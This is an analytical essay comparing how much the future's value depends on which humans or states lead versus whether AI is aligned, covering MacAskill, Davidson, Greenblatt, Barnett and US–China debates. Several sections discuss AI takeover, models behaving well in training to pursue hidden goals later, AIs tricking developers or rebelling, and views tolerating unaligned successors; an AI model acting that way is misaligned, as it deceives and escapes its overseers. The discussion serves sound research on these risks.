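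This is a good argument against the claim that humans agree almost completely, but alignment can matter much more than the choice of leader even if they agree far less than that. Suppose two human leaders would build futures worth 6% and 5% of the best possible future, and a misaligned AI would build one worth 0.01%. R is then 0.18, even though both leaders would lose more than 90% of the possible value. MacAskill considers the idea that human-led futures are much more like one another than like AI-led ones, and replies that they probably still vary dramatically in value. He is right that similar futures can differ greatly in value, but one human-led future would have to be worth at least about three times the other for R to reach 1 when M is close to zero.

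Broad convergence doesn't guarantee that a misaligned AI's future would be good either. An AI that takes over might never reflect on its goals, and if it isn't conscious, it can't learn from good experiences. Human leaders might also refuse to reflect. The table gives one invented set of values for each possibility.

| Scenario | A | B | M | Actor gap (points) | Alignment gap (points) | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
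| No convergence | 0.02% | 0.01% | 0.005% | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 |
| Human-only convergence | 80% | 70% | 0% | 10 | 75 | 0.13 |
| Broad convergence, both leaders reflect | 40% | 36% | 10% | 4 | 28 | 0.14 |
| Broad convergence, worse leader refuses to reflect | 40% | 2% | 10% | 38 | 11 | 3.5 |

Without convergence, R could be almost anything, but both gaps are tiny unless one of the leaders happens to share the evaluator's values. A leader's willingness to reflect may matter more than her initial views if convergence is broad.

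Someone unsure which scenario is true should average the gaps across scenarios before taking their ratio. Suppose she gives equal credence to no convergence, human-only convergence, and broad convergence with one leader who refuses to reflect. The actor gap averages 16 points and the alignment gap 29, so R for her overall choice is 0.56, whereas the three separate values of R average 1.5. The no-convergence scenario barely affects the 0.56 figure because so little value is at stake in it.

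### The calculation against seeking power

In the no-convergence scenario, other people will never come to share your values, so the future will be almost worthless by your standards unless you control it. This seems to support the ugly conclusion that you should get as much power as you can. Moorhouse and MacAskill agree that certainty about this scenario would be an argument for seeking power, though there may be other arguments against it. But they think people should act much more on the assumption of broad convergence.

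Their calculation starts with someone who has a billionth of all power in a world without convergence. They suppose the future is on track to be worth a hundred-millionth of what it would be worth if she had all the power. This fraction is ten times her share of power, because she might influence a major decision or benefit from moral trade. If a lifetime of successful power-seeking made her a hundred times as powerful, the fraction would rise to a millionth, a gain of about 0.000001.

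For the case of broad convergence, they suppose that Surviving is 80% and Flourishing is 10%. Raising Surviving by one part in 100,000 would then gain 0.00001 × 0.1 = 0.000001, the same as the gain from a lifetime of seeking power. Raising Flourishing by slightly more than one part in a million would gain the same amount. They think someone who devoted her life to raising either one could raise it by more than this.

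They offer no evidence for that beyond their own judgment. If 20,000 people each raised Surviving by one part in 100,000, they would eliminate the 20% risk, so this may be a high standard for an average career. The standard for Flourishing is easier to meet, since it would take about 720,000 careers meeting it to raise Flourishing from 10% to 100%.

The comparison also depends on how likely each scenario is. Someone who could raise Flourishing by one part in 100,000 would gain 0.000008 under broad convergence. That would be better than seeking power if broad convergence were at least about an eighth as likely as no convergence.

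In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that the argument fails for people who are already extremely powerful. Suppose someone has a thousandth of all power and could multiply it by a hundred. Even if the future's value by her standards only matched her share of power, she would gain about 0.1, or 100,000 times as much as the person in their example. So the calculation gives ordinary people a reason not to seek power, but gives a much weaker reason to the heads of state and company leaders most likely to control the first superintelligent AI. If there is no convergence, almost everyone else should expect a future those leaders control to be nearly worthless.

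### Does full value mean the same thing in each scenario?

The calculation gives the best outcome a value of 1 in both scenarios, but the best outcome is different in each. Without convergence, it is the future one person would create if she had all the power. With broad convergence, it is the best future according to a view that many kinds of minds would share. Treating the two as equally important raises the same problem as comparing theories of value without a common unit. If she cared 100 times as much about the best outcome in the no-convergence scenario, her gain from seeking power would count as 0.0001, and she would have to raise Flourishing by more than one part in 10,000 to match it.

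Moorhouse and MacAskill's other reason for focusing on broad convergence is that someone might care more about what happens in that scenario, though they call this reason much more debatable. MacAskill thinks he does care more, because he expects that after reflection he would be more likely to care strongly about value on a cosmic scale if there is broad convergence, and more likely to have preferences close to common sense if there isn't. Other people may feel the opposite.

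His expectation also fits poorly with the calculation, which assumes that the future's value to someone grows in proportion to their power. A billionth of the reachable galaxies is about 20 galaxies, far more than a common-sense utopia needs. If MacAskill's preferences were that easy to satisfy, the future might already be close to ideal by his standards, and he would have little to gain from more power, which is still a reason not to seek it, though a different one.

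Someone could set the scale by asking which bets she would accept. Suppose she thinks the two scenarios are equally likely and can add one percentage point to the chance of the best outcome in only one of them. If she has no preference between them, the calculation can give the best outcome in each scenario equal value. If she strongly prefers to improve the no-convergence scenario, seeking power may still be the better choice.

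### What an estimate of 5–10% leaves open

Will MacAskill's best guess for Flourishing is 5–10%, up from under 1% in 2022. This is an average over possible futures, so it doesn't show how much it matters who wins. R could have fallen even as the estimate rose.

Suppose M is zero and, without trade, two human leaders would build futures worth 1.8% and 0.1%, an average just below 1%. R is then 1.8. If both leaders allow trade and this adds 7 percentage points to each future, the futures are worth 8.8% and 7.1%, the average is about 8%, and R falls to 0.21. But if only the better leader allows trade, and that future rises to 15% while the other stays at 0.1%, the average is again about 8% and R is nearly 2.

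## How far individuals, states and AI systems differ as possible winners

Nobody has measured the actor gap or the alignment gap. People have published only judgments, often quick ones, about which winner would be worse and by roughly how much. Most of these compare a human ruler with a misaligned AI, or the United States with China.

### An AI or a human dictator?

Davidson (2025), in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, compares a misaligned AI that seizes power with a person who uses AI to seize it, and leans towards thinking the person would be worse. Forethought labels the piece a rough research note.

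Davidson first compares the average human with the average AI system. Evolution often favored selfishness and cruelty in humans, and people still gain from selfish behavior because others can't read their thoughts or watch them all the time. Developers reward AI systems for seeming helpful, harmless and honest, and can monitor them closely during training. He describes the AI systems of early 2025 as humble, cooperative and kind, and thinks most people are much less so. He accepts that superhuman AI will be harder to supervise, and that developers may accidentally reward it for deceiving them.

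But the AI or person who takes over won't be an average one, and a takeover is evidence that whoever carried it out has bad values. Davidson thinks we know roughly how much human values vary but much less about the values future AI will have. If only those with bad enough values seize power, this wider uncertainty can mean we should expect worse values from an AI that seizes power than from a human who does, even if AI is better on average.

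For example, suppose human values follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, while AI values have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 3. If every human and AI scoring below −1 seizes power, and no others do, the humans who seize it average −1.5 and the AIs that seize it average −2.8.

Davidson partly disagrees, arguing that whether someone seizes power depends mostly on how much they respect law, property and other people's freedom, and less on what they want in the long run. An agent with excellent goals but without that respect would also want to take over. So an AI takeover would clearly show that developers had failed to make the AI corrigible (willing to accept human correction), but it would be weaker evidence that they had given it bad goals.

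Suppose that about a quarter of the AIs in the example seize power, as before, but because they lack corrigibility, which has a correlation of only 0.3 with how good their values are. The values of those AIs would average −0.1, well above the humans' −1.5. The AIs' values are better on average than the humans' whenever the correlation is below about two-thirds (this reference's arithmetic). Nobody knows the real correlation, and a developer who failed to make an AI corrigible may well have failed to give it good values too.

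Davidson also thinks a person willing to seize the world for himself or a small group is more likely than most to have "dark triad" traits (narcissism, manipulativeness and psychopathy). Humans can be sadistic or vengeful, and someone with absolute power could cause suffering on an enormous scale. An AI with alien goals would have neither motive. But people are often cruel because they gain from it, and a ruler with total security and unlimited wealth would have less to gain from mistreating anyone.

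Finally, Davidson expects a human ruler to make more catastrophic mistakes than an AI, for example in handling threats, and he considers this very important. But he concedes that a human who followed AI advice could do equally well, so this point counts only against rulers who would ignore it.

### Would a kind AI stay kind?

Davidson's main doubt about his argument is that future AI may learn mostly from automatically scored tasks, such as programming. Such training rewards drives like making progress minute by minute and avoiding anything the task doesn't require. An AI with those drives might fill the future with something almost worthless. He still expects developers to do some training for kindness, so he thinks the AI would waste large parts of the future but also create a lot of value. To make a better outcome more likely, he suggests training a programming AI in a simulated company,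 where it deals with colleagues and customers and sometimes gets feedback on how it treats them.

Davidson also posted *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* on the forum LessWrong, where one commenter thought he was right if alignment is easy, but expected the growing use of rewards for results in AI training to make it hard. If so, AI would be more likely to take over, and its values would also be worse if it did.

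Another commenter argued that an AI clever enough to take over would behave well during training whatever its goals, because that would earn it the reward and leave it free to pursue those goals later. Training would then select for skill at earning rewards, and the AI's good behavior would be little evidence of its goals. This is a serious problem for Davidson's first step, because his evidence that AI is nice comes from how it behaves while its developers are in control.

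He also expects AI to care about things humans would recognize, because he thinks the world divides naturally into concepts that both humans and AI would learn. A critic replied that AI systems often learn goals their trainers never intended, such as identifying rulers instead of tumors. The critic conceded that researchers could describe that goal in human terms, and had only an intuition that this would get harder with more complex systems. But even if humans can easily understand an AI's goal, achieving it can still be worthless.

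Another disagreement was about which AI to consider. Extra alignment work mostly changes the outcome in close cases, so one commenter would compare a world that barely solves alignment with one that barely fails. A nearly aligned AI would be more likely to keep some human values, so M would be higher in these cases than on average, and the alignment gap would be smaller.

### What would a dictator do with distant galaxies?

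Several commenters thought even a terrible human ruler would be better. They argued that few competent people want humanity to die out, and that most human desires, such as the desire to be loved or feared, involve other people. The reply was that every conqueror so far has needed other people. Hitler needed the cooperation of his inner circle, but a ruler who could replace people with more amusing or obedient AIs might have little use for them.

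Others thought human rule would be easier to recover from, because humans die and can change their minds. This advantage depends on the ruler not using AI to entrench himself.

The argument that matters most on a cosmic scale came from a commenter, who said that people who crave power can have terrible plans for those around them but rarely have strong preferences about other galaxies. On this view, the places a dictator sees might be awful, those he can easily communicate with somewhat better, and most of the universe pretty good. Another commenter objected that a ruler who wanted to live as long as possible would send out probes to turn all reachable matter into stored energy for himself.

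A ruler's indifference to distant galaxies is therefore useful only if he lets others have them. If they use them well, his cruelty hardly matters on a linear view, because he has ruined only one galaxy in 20 billion, unless harms have far more weight than goods. On a view that counts goods and bads separately, the same cruelty could remove much of the whole future's value. Fussy views can therefore differ on whether a sadist who stays in his own galaxy is almost harmless or catastrophic, although ordinary politics would condemn him either way.

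### What is a misaligned AI's future worth?

In a 2021 podcast interview with Filan, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano guessed that failure to align AI makes the future 10–20% worse in expectation. That figure already allows for the chance that alignment succeeds, so it does not mean that a misaligned AI would preserve 80–90% of the value. If people failed as badly as possible, he would expect to lose close to 100%, though the result would probably not be quite as bad as a barren Earth.

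Christiano also said that humanity will fall short of its potential and that the 10–20% is a minority of the shortfall. If "minority" means less than half, he expected a total loss of more than 20–40%, most of it from other causes. This supports MacAskill's claim that alignment isn't the whole problem, but it doesn't imply that Flourishing is as low as 5–10%.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, gave an estimate closer to M. In a December 2023 comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, he guessed that an AI that took over would achieve 10–30% of the value of human control, and he put the chance of such a takeover at perhaps 25%. He was replying to Barnett (2023), *What is the current most representative EA AI x-risk argument?*, which asked for the best case for expecting an AI catastrophe so that Barnett could write a critique of it.

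| Who | Situation | Compared with | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | Average, including the chance that alignment succeeds | Humanity's potential | 10–20% lost |
| Christiano | Alignment fails as badly as possible | Humanity's potential | Close to 100% lost |
| Greenblatt | AI takes over | Human control | 10–30% kept |
| Greenblatt | Aliens get the universe | Human control | 50–90% kept |
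| Barnett | Unaligned AI, built now | Aligned AI, built now | 15% kept |
| Barnett | Unaligned AI, built in 100 years | Aligned AI, built now | 25% kept |
| Barnett | Aligned AI, built in 100 years | Aligned AI, built now | 50% kept |

These figures use different baselines, so they can't simply be averaged. Barnett's scale also partly reflects his concern for people now alive and their communities and values. He thinks a century's delay would halve the value of aligned AI, mainly because much of what he cares about will be gone by then. Someone who cared only about the total value of the far future would think the delay mattered little.

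Greenblatt's figure is relative to the value of a future under human control, which may itself be small. If the average human-led future is worth 7.5% of a best feasible one, the middle of MacAskill's range, then M is between 0.75% and 2.25%. By this reference's arithmetic, R then reaches 1 when the better human leader's future is worth about 2.1 to 2.6 times the worse one's, compared with three times when M is zero. Greenblatt said he had spent about one day thinking about the question. He guessed that the people he would want to defer to had together spent less than three years of full-time work on it.

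### Why Barnett and Greenblatt disagree

Barnett found it bizarre that Greenblatt would rather hand the universe to aliens than to AI. He argued that developers train AI on human writing and will presumably try hard to give it good values, while nothing comparable would make aliens resemble us. He suspected that Greenblatt was biased toward biological beings, and compared the view to preferring aliens over our own genetically engineered descendants.

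Greenblatt answered that an AI takeover is strong evidence that the developers' efforts failed. He asked Barnett to imagine an AI that spends the equivalent of 100 million years predicting low-quality text, after which developers select it aggressively for results, including results it gets by tricking them. He considers this example somewhat worse than the typical case. He also thinks we should be fairly willing to swap places with aliens because their position is similar to ours, but he finds this argument less convincing for AI. Barnett replied that evolution and culture reward deception too, and that many people would say one thing if asked how they would act as world dictator and do another if they became one.

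Barnett also doubts that losing human control would be as bad for a utilitarian as people worried about AI often assume. A utilitarian cares about welfare or satisfied preferences, whoever has them. Few humans are total utilitarians, and many would spend a fortune mainly on themselves and their families. If AIs were conscious and enjoyed getting what they wanted, their consumption might be as valuable as ours, and there might be many more of them than of us. A hedonist would consider an AI civilization worthless if the AIs weren't conscious.

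Greenblatt replied that a version of this argument leaves out the considerations that matter most to a utilitarian who cares about scale. A computer may produce far more value when someone designs it for that purpose than when value is a by-product of other work. Nearly all the value of the future could then come from the few people or AIs who try to create it. The comparison between humans and AIs would depend on which were more likely to try, and on whether they would be right about what is valuable.

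If value is fat-tailed, a future of contented AI consumers would score low on a linear theory, as would a future of contented human consumers. On an easygoing theory, a misaligned AI's future could be mostly great if the AIs were conscious and happy. Barnett's case for tolerating unaligned AI is therefore strongest if eutopia is easy to reach. Even then, the deaths of everyone now alive would be a reason to prevent a takeover.

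### Humanity forever, or a worthy successor?

Some people think humans should stay in charge forever, while others think it would be fine, or even better, for another kind of mind to inherit the future if it were a worthy successor. Barnett is closer to the second view. He said he would identify more with an AI trained to behave like him than with the human species, and wouldn't obviously object to giving it power at the expense of "real humans".

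Greenblatt also rejects permanent human rule. In his ideal future, literal humans would use only a trivial share of resources, and most would go to minds that have much better experiences or need far fewer resources to run. He would let everyone live as long as they liked and set aside at least a trillionth of all resources for the continuity of human civilization. A trillionth of the 10²² reachable stars is ten billion, more than one for every person alive.

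Someone who believes in worthy successors can still oppose an AI takeover. Greenblatt wants existing humans to think carefully about which slightly wiser beings to defer to, and those beings to think carefully before deferring to others. In a takeover, the choice would instead depend on whatever motives training happened to produce. He quoted an essay by Christiano to counter the idea that AIs are like our children and that we should welcome whatever they choose. Christiano thought it equally realistic to picture an automated PepsiCo spreading through the universe, maximizing some strange analog of profit. Barnett agreed that people should try to align AI and shouldn't be happy with whatever it chooses, and Greenblatt concluded that he and Barnett might disagree only slightly about the numbers.

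People who value the human species for its own sake have a reason to want alignment that a linear view may not include. They can consider extinction terrible even if the AI that replaced us would create more value. On a linear view, keeping humans in control is valuable mainly because they might later choose something better, so their willingness to reflect is crucial. A permanent human government that refused to consider successors could lose nearly as much value as a misaligned AI.

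### The case for an American lead

The usual political argument is about which states should lead. Arthur Herman, writing for the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, argues that the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) wants to replace societies based on Western liberal principles with its own "totalitarian template". The AI company Anthropic argues that the CCP's AI efforts have stayed close to the frontier by evading export controls and by distillation (training a model on the outputs of a better one). If the United States and its allies stop both, Anthropic thinks they may be able to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months. It says such a lead by 2028 would be enormously advantageous and would help efforts to work with Chinese experts on AI safety. Anthropic's commercial interest in this policy is a reason to check its argument carefully, but doesn't make the argument wrong.

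In *How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be?*, OscarD (2025) tried to assess, from a fairly utilitarian perspective, how much of the far future's value depends on which country wins. He works in international AI governance but claims no particular expertise on China. He is fairly confident that an American-led future would be better than a CCP-dominated one, but quite unsure by how much.

He thinks the most familiar complaints about the CCP matter much less over the long run. Its persecution of Uyghurs and Tibetans is deeply tragic, but the victims would be a tiny fraction of the trillions of people who might live in the future. A government that nobody could overthrow might have less reason to censor its citizens, and superintelligent planners might avoid disasters like the Great Leap Forward. He tentatively expects the average person in such a future to be fairly well off, but admits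 that authoritarian regimes have rarely relaxed their control even when they were secure.

The argument about minorities is incomplete. Uyghurs may become a negligible share of the future population, but a government's treatment of them is evidence of how it would treat other powerless groups, including digital minds, which could make up most of that population.

OscarD thinks the larger difference is in moral innovation. He says most recent expansions of moral concern, such as those to women, ethnic minorities and animals, began in the West. He also thinks that the correct moral view is probably strange and that liberal democracies take strange new ideas more seriously. He attributes the difference to the CCP's system of government rather than to Chinese values, because Taiwan shares much of China's cultural heritage but is far more liberal. He gives little weight to China's ranking last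 of 24 countries in charitable giving, at 0.03% of GDP compared with 1.44% in the United States, because the cultures and economies differ so much.

His other two reasons concern the transition to superintelligence. He expects a Chinese lead to reduce the chance of solving alignment, because fewer people in China work on the problem and a narrow lead would leave little time for safety. He finds the effect on the risk of war unclear, since a large American lead might persuade China that it can't win, or make it desperate. Both reasons could matter a great deal, but they affect whether alignment succeeds and humanity survives, so they aren't part of the actor gap.

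### Objections to the American case

One commenter replied that the moral views OscarD should fear most, such as the belief that some people deserve eternal punishment, are also more common in the West. Another had helped run a survey in which about 16–19% of Chinese respondents consistently endorsed creating or keeping a system of eternal extreme punishment, compared with about 10–14% of Americans. The researchers had first excluded nearly two-thirds of the original 2,980 respondents across all countries, mostly for careless or dishonest answers. A critic suspected that the remaining Chinese answers were still noisier than the American ones.

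Even if the survey is accurate, it is better evidence of a danger common to both countries than of a difference between them. Most people in both countries didn't consistently endorse creating a hell, but at least about one in ten did. If leaders were as likely as their citizens to hold this view, either country would have a substantial chance of producing a ruler who wanted to create one. On a theory that sums goods and bads separately, that would be a reason to fear a future led by either country.

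Other commenters thought the essay compared today's governments rather than future ones. The outlook of China's leaders has changed several times in the past century, and the United States might not remain a liberal democracy after building superintelligent AI. One commenter expected pluralism to disappear in every country, because copies of a single AI would run the economy more efficiently than people or AIs with different values. Another pointed out that even if a Chinese victory would be worse, trying to prevent it might not be worth the danger.

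In *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, Tomás B. (2025) asked whether anyone had justified the assumption that American AGI would be better than Chinese AGI. He is a citizen of neither country, and he wondered what his life would be like as a foreigner under an AI aligned with the American Constitution or with "Marxism with Chinese characteristics".

In the replies, Erich Grunewald pointed to America's free press, courts and elections, which could expose reckless decisions or stop someone from using early AGI to take power. Jackson Wagner thought China had a much smaller community working on the dangers of superintelligence. Mitchell Porter quoted a May 2024 Concordia AI report of nearly 15 Chinese technical papers a month on frontier AI safety, which suggests the community was small but growing.

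A commenter called sanyer doubted that any country could align superintelligent AI with democracy. Whoever controlled it would have a decisive advantage over everyone else in the country, which would destroy the checks and balances that Grunewald valued. If sanyer is right, American institutions would add much to the future's long-term value only if they influenced who got control or continued to bind that person afterward.

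The June 2026 LessWrong post *China won't win the AI race but would it be much worse if it did?* predicts that the United States will win but concludes that a Chinese victory wouldn't be much worse. One reason it gives is that the CCP is obsessed with keeping power, so it would see a rogue AI as a threat and try to stop it. China also seemed willing to put other goals ahead of speed. It was refusing advanced Nvidia chips in order to build up its own industry, and publicizing court rulings that protect workers whom AI might replace.

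The post's author also found no good evidence that training models to follow government censorship makes them better at lying. In one comparison, a Chinese model had a deception rate of 14.5%, while two open models from OpenAI had rates of about 47% and 59%. On sharing the benefits of AI, the author would slightly prefer American labs, but expects an oligarchy in either case. A commenter objected that the author said too little about how the CCP could use AI to enforce ideological loyalty, and the author agreed that this part was vague.

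That omission matters more for the far future than most of the evidence in the post. How often a model lies in a 2026 test is almost no evidence of the values its owners would spread through space. The CCP's love of control might make it quick to shut down a rogue AI, but it could also make it quick to silence anyone who questioned official morality. That would make the future less valuable if alignment succeeded, even though the same trait improves the odds of alignment. It could therefore be right to trust such a government more than its rivals to prevent an AI takeover, but less than its rivals to decide what happens afterward.

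### Which differences matter on a cosmic scale?

Political arguments and fussy theories of value can favor the same country for different reasons. The table gives this report's own interpretation of how much each feature of a leader matters. The right-hand column again assumes a low limit on value.

| Feature | Ordinary politics | Linear view | Goods and bads summed separately |
|---|---|---|---|
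| Prosperity and freedom for existing citizens | Central | Slight in itself | Slight, unless people suffer badly |
| Openness to reflection | Useful, but rarely decides an election | Often decisive, since few people start with the right view | Important for recognizing hidden harms |
| Pluralism | Protects people from the government | Valuable if minorities keep resources they can use or trade | Valuable for correcting errors, but dangerous if cruel groups can do as they like |
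| Cruelty | A very serious charge | Depends on its scale and the weight of harms | Close to decisive, even on a small scale |
| Concern for other minds | Usually a minor issue | Potentially decisive, as most future minds may not be human | Potentially decisive, for the same reason |

Nationality is at best indirect evidence of the features in the table. One commenter on OscarD's essay suggested that if power becomes concentrated, we should ask how the people who hold it prefer to work out what to do, and whether they would use technology to become wiser.

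Suppose a leader who is open to reflection would build a future worth 20% of the possible value, and a closed-minded leader would build one worth 2%. Suppose an American victory has a 40% chance of putting an open leader in charge, and a Chinese victory has a 20% chance. An American-led future would then be worth 9.2% on average and a Chinese-led one 5.6%. The 3.6-point gap between the countries is a fifth of the 18-point gap between the two kinds of leader. If a misaligned AI's future is worth 1%, R for the two countries is 0.56. If a Chinese victory instead has a 30% chance of putting an open leader in charge, R falls to 0.25.

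The same example can include the effect on alignment. If alignment has an 80% chance of success whoever leads, an American lead is worth 2.9 points more than a Chinese one. If a Chinese lead cuts that chance to 70%, the advantage grows to 3.3 points. All these inputs are invented, and the debate offers the least evidence for the two that matter most, the chances of getting an open leader.

An average can also hide the worst outcomes. One commenter expected an American-led future to be more variable than a Chinese-led one, and so perhaps more likely to go extremely badly. On a linear view that gives harms no extra weight, a higher chance of an excellent future could make up for this, but it probably couldn't if goods and harms are summed separately and the bad outcomes involve lasting cruelty.

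## What the argument implies for racing, backing an actor or spreading power

Suppose two states are competing to build superintelligent AI. With aligned AI, one would create a future worth 10% of the best feasible one, and the other a future worth 1%. Helping the better state win could gain nine percentage points. But even that state would lose 90% of the possible value, which is a reason to prevent any single actor from deciding the future alone. The premise that very good futures are rare therefore supports both backing the better state and preventing either from winning outright.

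MacAskill sees the appeal of backing an actor. Whoever holds power during the transition to superintelligence will make decisions about safety, digital minds, space and much else, so wiser leaders could improve many of those decisions at once. He wants leaders who are cooperative, humble, emotionally stable and morally serious. AI researchers can influence who leads by choosing where to work, at least until AI automates their jobs. Investors, customers, journalists and voters also have some influence.

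### How much safety is a better winner worth?

The following calculation is this reference's own. It uses R, the actor gap divided by the alignment gap, and assumes that two actors start with equal chances of winning if alignment succeeds. Let *a* be the chance that it does. An extra percentage point on the better actor's chance of winning gains *a* × 0.01 × the actor gap, because it makes no difference who was ahead if alignment fails. Taking a point off the chance of alignment loses 0.01 × the alignment gap. So for each point that a race adds to the better actor's chance of winning, it is worth giving up at most

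*a* × R

points of alignment probability. With *a* at 0.8, the limit is 0.8 points when R is 1 and 0.16 points when R is 0.2. The price per point falls as the race goes on, because a failure of alignment costs more when a better actor would otherwise have won.

| R | Most worth giving up for one point | Most worth giving up to go from 50% to 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.16 points | 3.1 points |
| 0.56 | 0.45 points | 8.1 points |
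| 1 | 0.8 points | 13.3 points |
| 2 | 1.6 points | 22.9 points |

The second row uses the invented comparison between the United States and China, in which an American-led future is worth 9.2%, a Chinese-led one 5.6% and a misaligned AI's 1%. In that example, someone could accept a substantial loss of safety to shift the odds by 20 points toward the United States. But the calculation leaves out several things, most of which make racing look worse.

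One risk of racing is war. In the same example, the future is worth about 6.1% of its possible value on average, so each extra percentage point of extinction risk lowers that value by 0.061 points. Raising the better actor's chance of winning by one point adds only 0.029. A race therefore has to raise that chance by more than two points to make up for one point of extinction risk. A war that killed billions without ending humanity could also do lasting damage. MacAskill worries that it might destroy existing democracies and leave behind a culture that was less trusting, less cooperative and less open to new moral ideas. He suspects that the world is already more democratic than it would be if history ran again.

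Rivals also respond. Suppose one state cuts corners on safety, which lowers the chance of alignment by five points and raises its own chance of winning by 20. If its rival does the same, the odds are even again and the chance of alignment has fallen from 80% to 70%. This could easily happen, because each state may sincerely believe that it is the better one.

At least one of them would be wrong, and an outside supporter might be too. Someone might be 60% sure which actor is better, with the gap just as large in the other direction if she is mistaken. Her expected gain from helping her favorite would then be a fifth of what the table assumes, and it would be zero if she were only 50% sure.

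The argument omits one reason to race. A state with a comfortable lead can slow down when the work becomes dangerous without being overtaken, so getting ahead could make alignment more likely. MacAskill suggests the United States might secure such a lead by investing heavily, protecting its models from theft, attracting Chinese researchers and restricting chip exports. This works only if the leader does slow down, and it would leave one country with enormous power.

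A lead could also come from an agreement. MacAskill thinks China might let the United States go first if the United States made credible promises to share power and wealth and to respect China's sovereignty. He argues that 80% of a very large pie is much better than an 80% chance of the whole pie and a 20% chance of nothing. That is true for anyone whose wants are easy to satisfy, but someone with linear preferences would value the two equally and would need another reason to accept the deal, such as a lower risk of war or misalignment.

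### The case against a single winner

In a February 2026 interview with Wiblin, MacAskill said he strongly favored distributing power, while many people who worry about existential risk favor concentrating it. He didn't consider their view crazy, because if many actors could each release a bioweapon or build a misaligned superintelligence, it may be safer to have only a few, or one.

He objects that any single actor probably has the wrong moral view and would still have it after reflection. The process of gaining supreme power also tends to select bad people, and he gave Stalin, Hitler and Mao as examples. Even a decent person might reflect less once in charge, because a dictator has no equals to argue with, and people often improve their ideas through such arguments.

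For similar reasons, he prefers a coalition of democracies to a project run by the United States alone. Any one democracy has a reasonable chance of becoming authoritarian, but several are unlikely to do so together, and if several countries wrote the AI's constitution, it would be less likely to make the AI loyal to one head of state. If five countries each had an independent 20% chance of becoming authoritarian, the chance of all five doing so would be about 0.03%. The real chance must be higher, because the same technology could undermine all of them by making their citizens' labor unnecessary. A coalition also gives little protection if one member physically controls the computers.

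The countries that supply the chip industry could make a coalition more equal. MacAskill points out that Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan control essential or nearly essential parts of the supply chain, and that advanced chip factories take a long time to build. These countries would have considerable bargaining power early on. Germany and Japan could increase their bargaining power by hosting factories for the most advanced chips.

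His own recommendations can conflict. To keep autocracies from dominating the world, he suggests speeding up AI development in democracies and slowing it down elsewhere. He also wants to stop any single country from dominating, because even a democracy might become autocratic once it no longer needs human workers or soldiers. A policy that puts the United States far ahead of China helps with the first aim but undermines the second, unless power within the United States is widely spread.

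Personal ambition raises a related problem, because people often consider themselves the most responsible actor. People who mean well may give in to temptation once they have power, or come to want different things. They may also have been wrong about their motives from the start, since evolution could have favored people who sincerely believed they would use power well and then didn't. MacAskill adds that people cooperate more readily with someone who tries to increase what everyone gets than with someone who wants a larger share. But he notes that the campaigns against slavery and for women's votes spent decades building influence, and that well-meaning people can trust bad actors too much.

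### Decisions to delay and decisions to get right

MacAskill warns that nobody has examined his practical proposals closely and that many may turn out to be useless or harmful. Several would keep options open. To prevent a coup, governments could require AI to obey the law and to refuse to help anyone seize power. They could also buy military AI from more than one company and have several branches of government oversee it. Security rules would have to apply to senior executives too, because an executive could secretly train a system to be loyal to himself.

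New laws and institutions could also expire unless people renewed them. Thomas Jefferson thought every constitution should lapse after 19 years. Intelsat, the international project that built the first global satellite communications network, started with interim agreements. Negotiations on permanent ones began after five years and took another four, and the temporary start helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. For a society of fast digital minds, expiry could depend on the amount of computation done instead of on calendar years. Rivals may spend heavily on gaining influence before each renewal, though.

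Space is an obvious subject for temporary rules. The sun gives off about a billion times as much energy as reaches Earth, so a company or country that captured most of it could outgrow the rest without using force. Since 2015, American law has allowed citizens and companies to own what they extract from asteroids. MacAskill suggests that new space laws and treaties include a clause making claims outside the solar system depend on international agreement. Few people care about such claims yet, so the clause might meet little resistance.

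Moorhouse is less hopeful about treaties, and agreed with a critic in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* that nobody should expect binding ones to hold against a state with a decisive advantage. He still thinks space deserves study, partly because other policy options exist and partly because satellites and orbital data centers could affect how AI develops. But he doesn't think it should be the next big cause for effective altruists.

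Decisions about digital minds may come sooner, and MacAskill expects companies to train AI systems not to ask for rights, so that the companies can keep owning them. He therefore wants people to discuss economic and political rights now, as well as welfare. Paying AI systems for their work might also give them less reason to rebel, but granting them too many rights too early could help them take control.

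He also wants better ways of making decisions together. Most democracies ask voters to name one candidate, which reveals very little about what they want, although researchers have known of better methods for decades. AI could help voters understand the issues and express more detailed preferences. Independent agencies could rate AI models by how much they improve their users' judgment. Donors could pay for AI to do large amounts of research on humanity's long-term choices as soon as it could do that research well enough.

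The character of AI matters for the same reason. A president with honest advisers will usually do better than one surrounded by flatterers. AI with good values might also produce a better future if it seized power, perhaps leaving humans a flourishing society on Earth. But developers who had lost control of an AI would probably also have failed to give it good values. MacAskill would like AI to be uncertain about morality and to want whatever is best. He doubts that companies will build such an AI, because they prefer models whose moral judgments are predictable and uncontroversial, and because an AI with moral aims of its own may be harder to correct.

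### A waystation instead of a destination

Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) gives these proposals a common aim. A viatopia is a halfway stage from which society is likely to reach a near-best future, even if nobody yet knows what that future would look like. Similarly, teenagers who don't know what they want to do with their lives can still know that a good education will help.

The essay contrasts this with two other approaches. Utopians choose an ideal society and try to build it, but most past utopias now look dreadful, and our descendants would probably feel the same about ours. Others reject grand visions and fix urgent problems one at a time, which Karl Popper called piecemeal engineering and the futurist Kevin Kelly calls protopianism. Forethought thinks this second approach gives too little guidance for a period when many huge problems arrive together. For example, it doesn't settle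 whether to speed AI up to cure diseases or slow it down to become wiser first.

John Rawls used the term "primary goods" for things that rational people want whatever else they want, such as health and freedom of thought. Forethought proposes similar goods for whole societies, including wealth, scientific knowledge, a very low risk of catastrophe, and the ability to trade and to avoid war. A viatopia would also keep many futures possible, encourage people to reflect, and let better arguments win over time. One version is the "long reflection", an idea MacAskill and Toby Ord promoted earlier, in which humanity first makes itself safe and then takes its time working out what a good future would be.

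These conditions can conflict. Forethought wants viatopian institutions to be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn them, but stable institutions may preserve their founders' mistakes. In the interview with Wiblin, MacAskill compared the aim to the American Constitutional Convention, which fixed a process for making decisions and left room for experiments. The constitution it produced also protected slavery, which took a civil war to end. Enslaved people had the most at stake but no say in the process, and digital minds could be in the same position.

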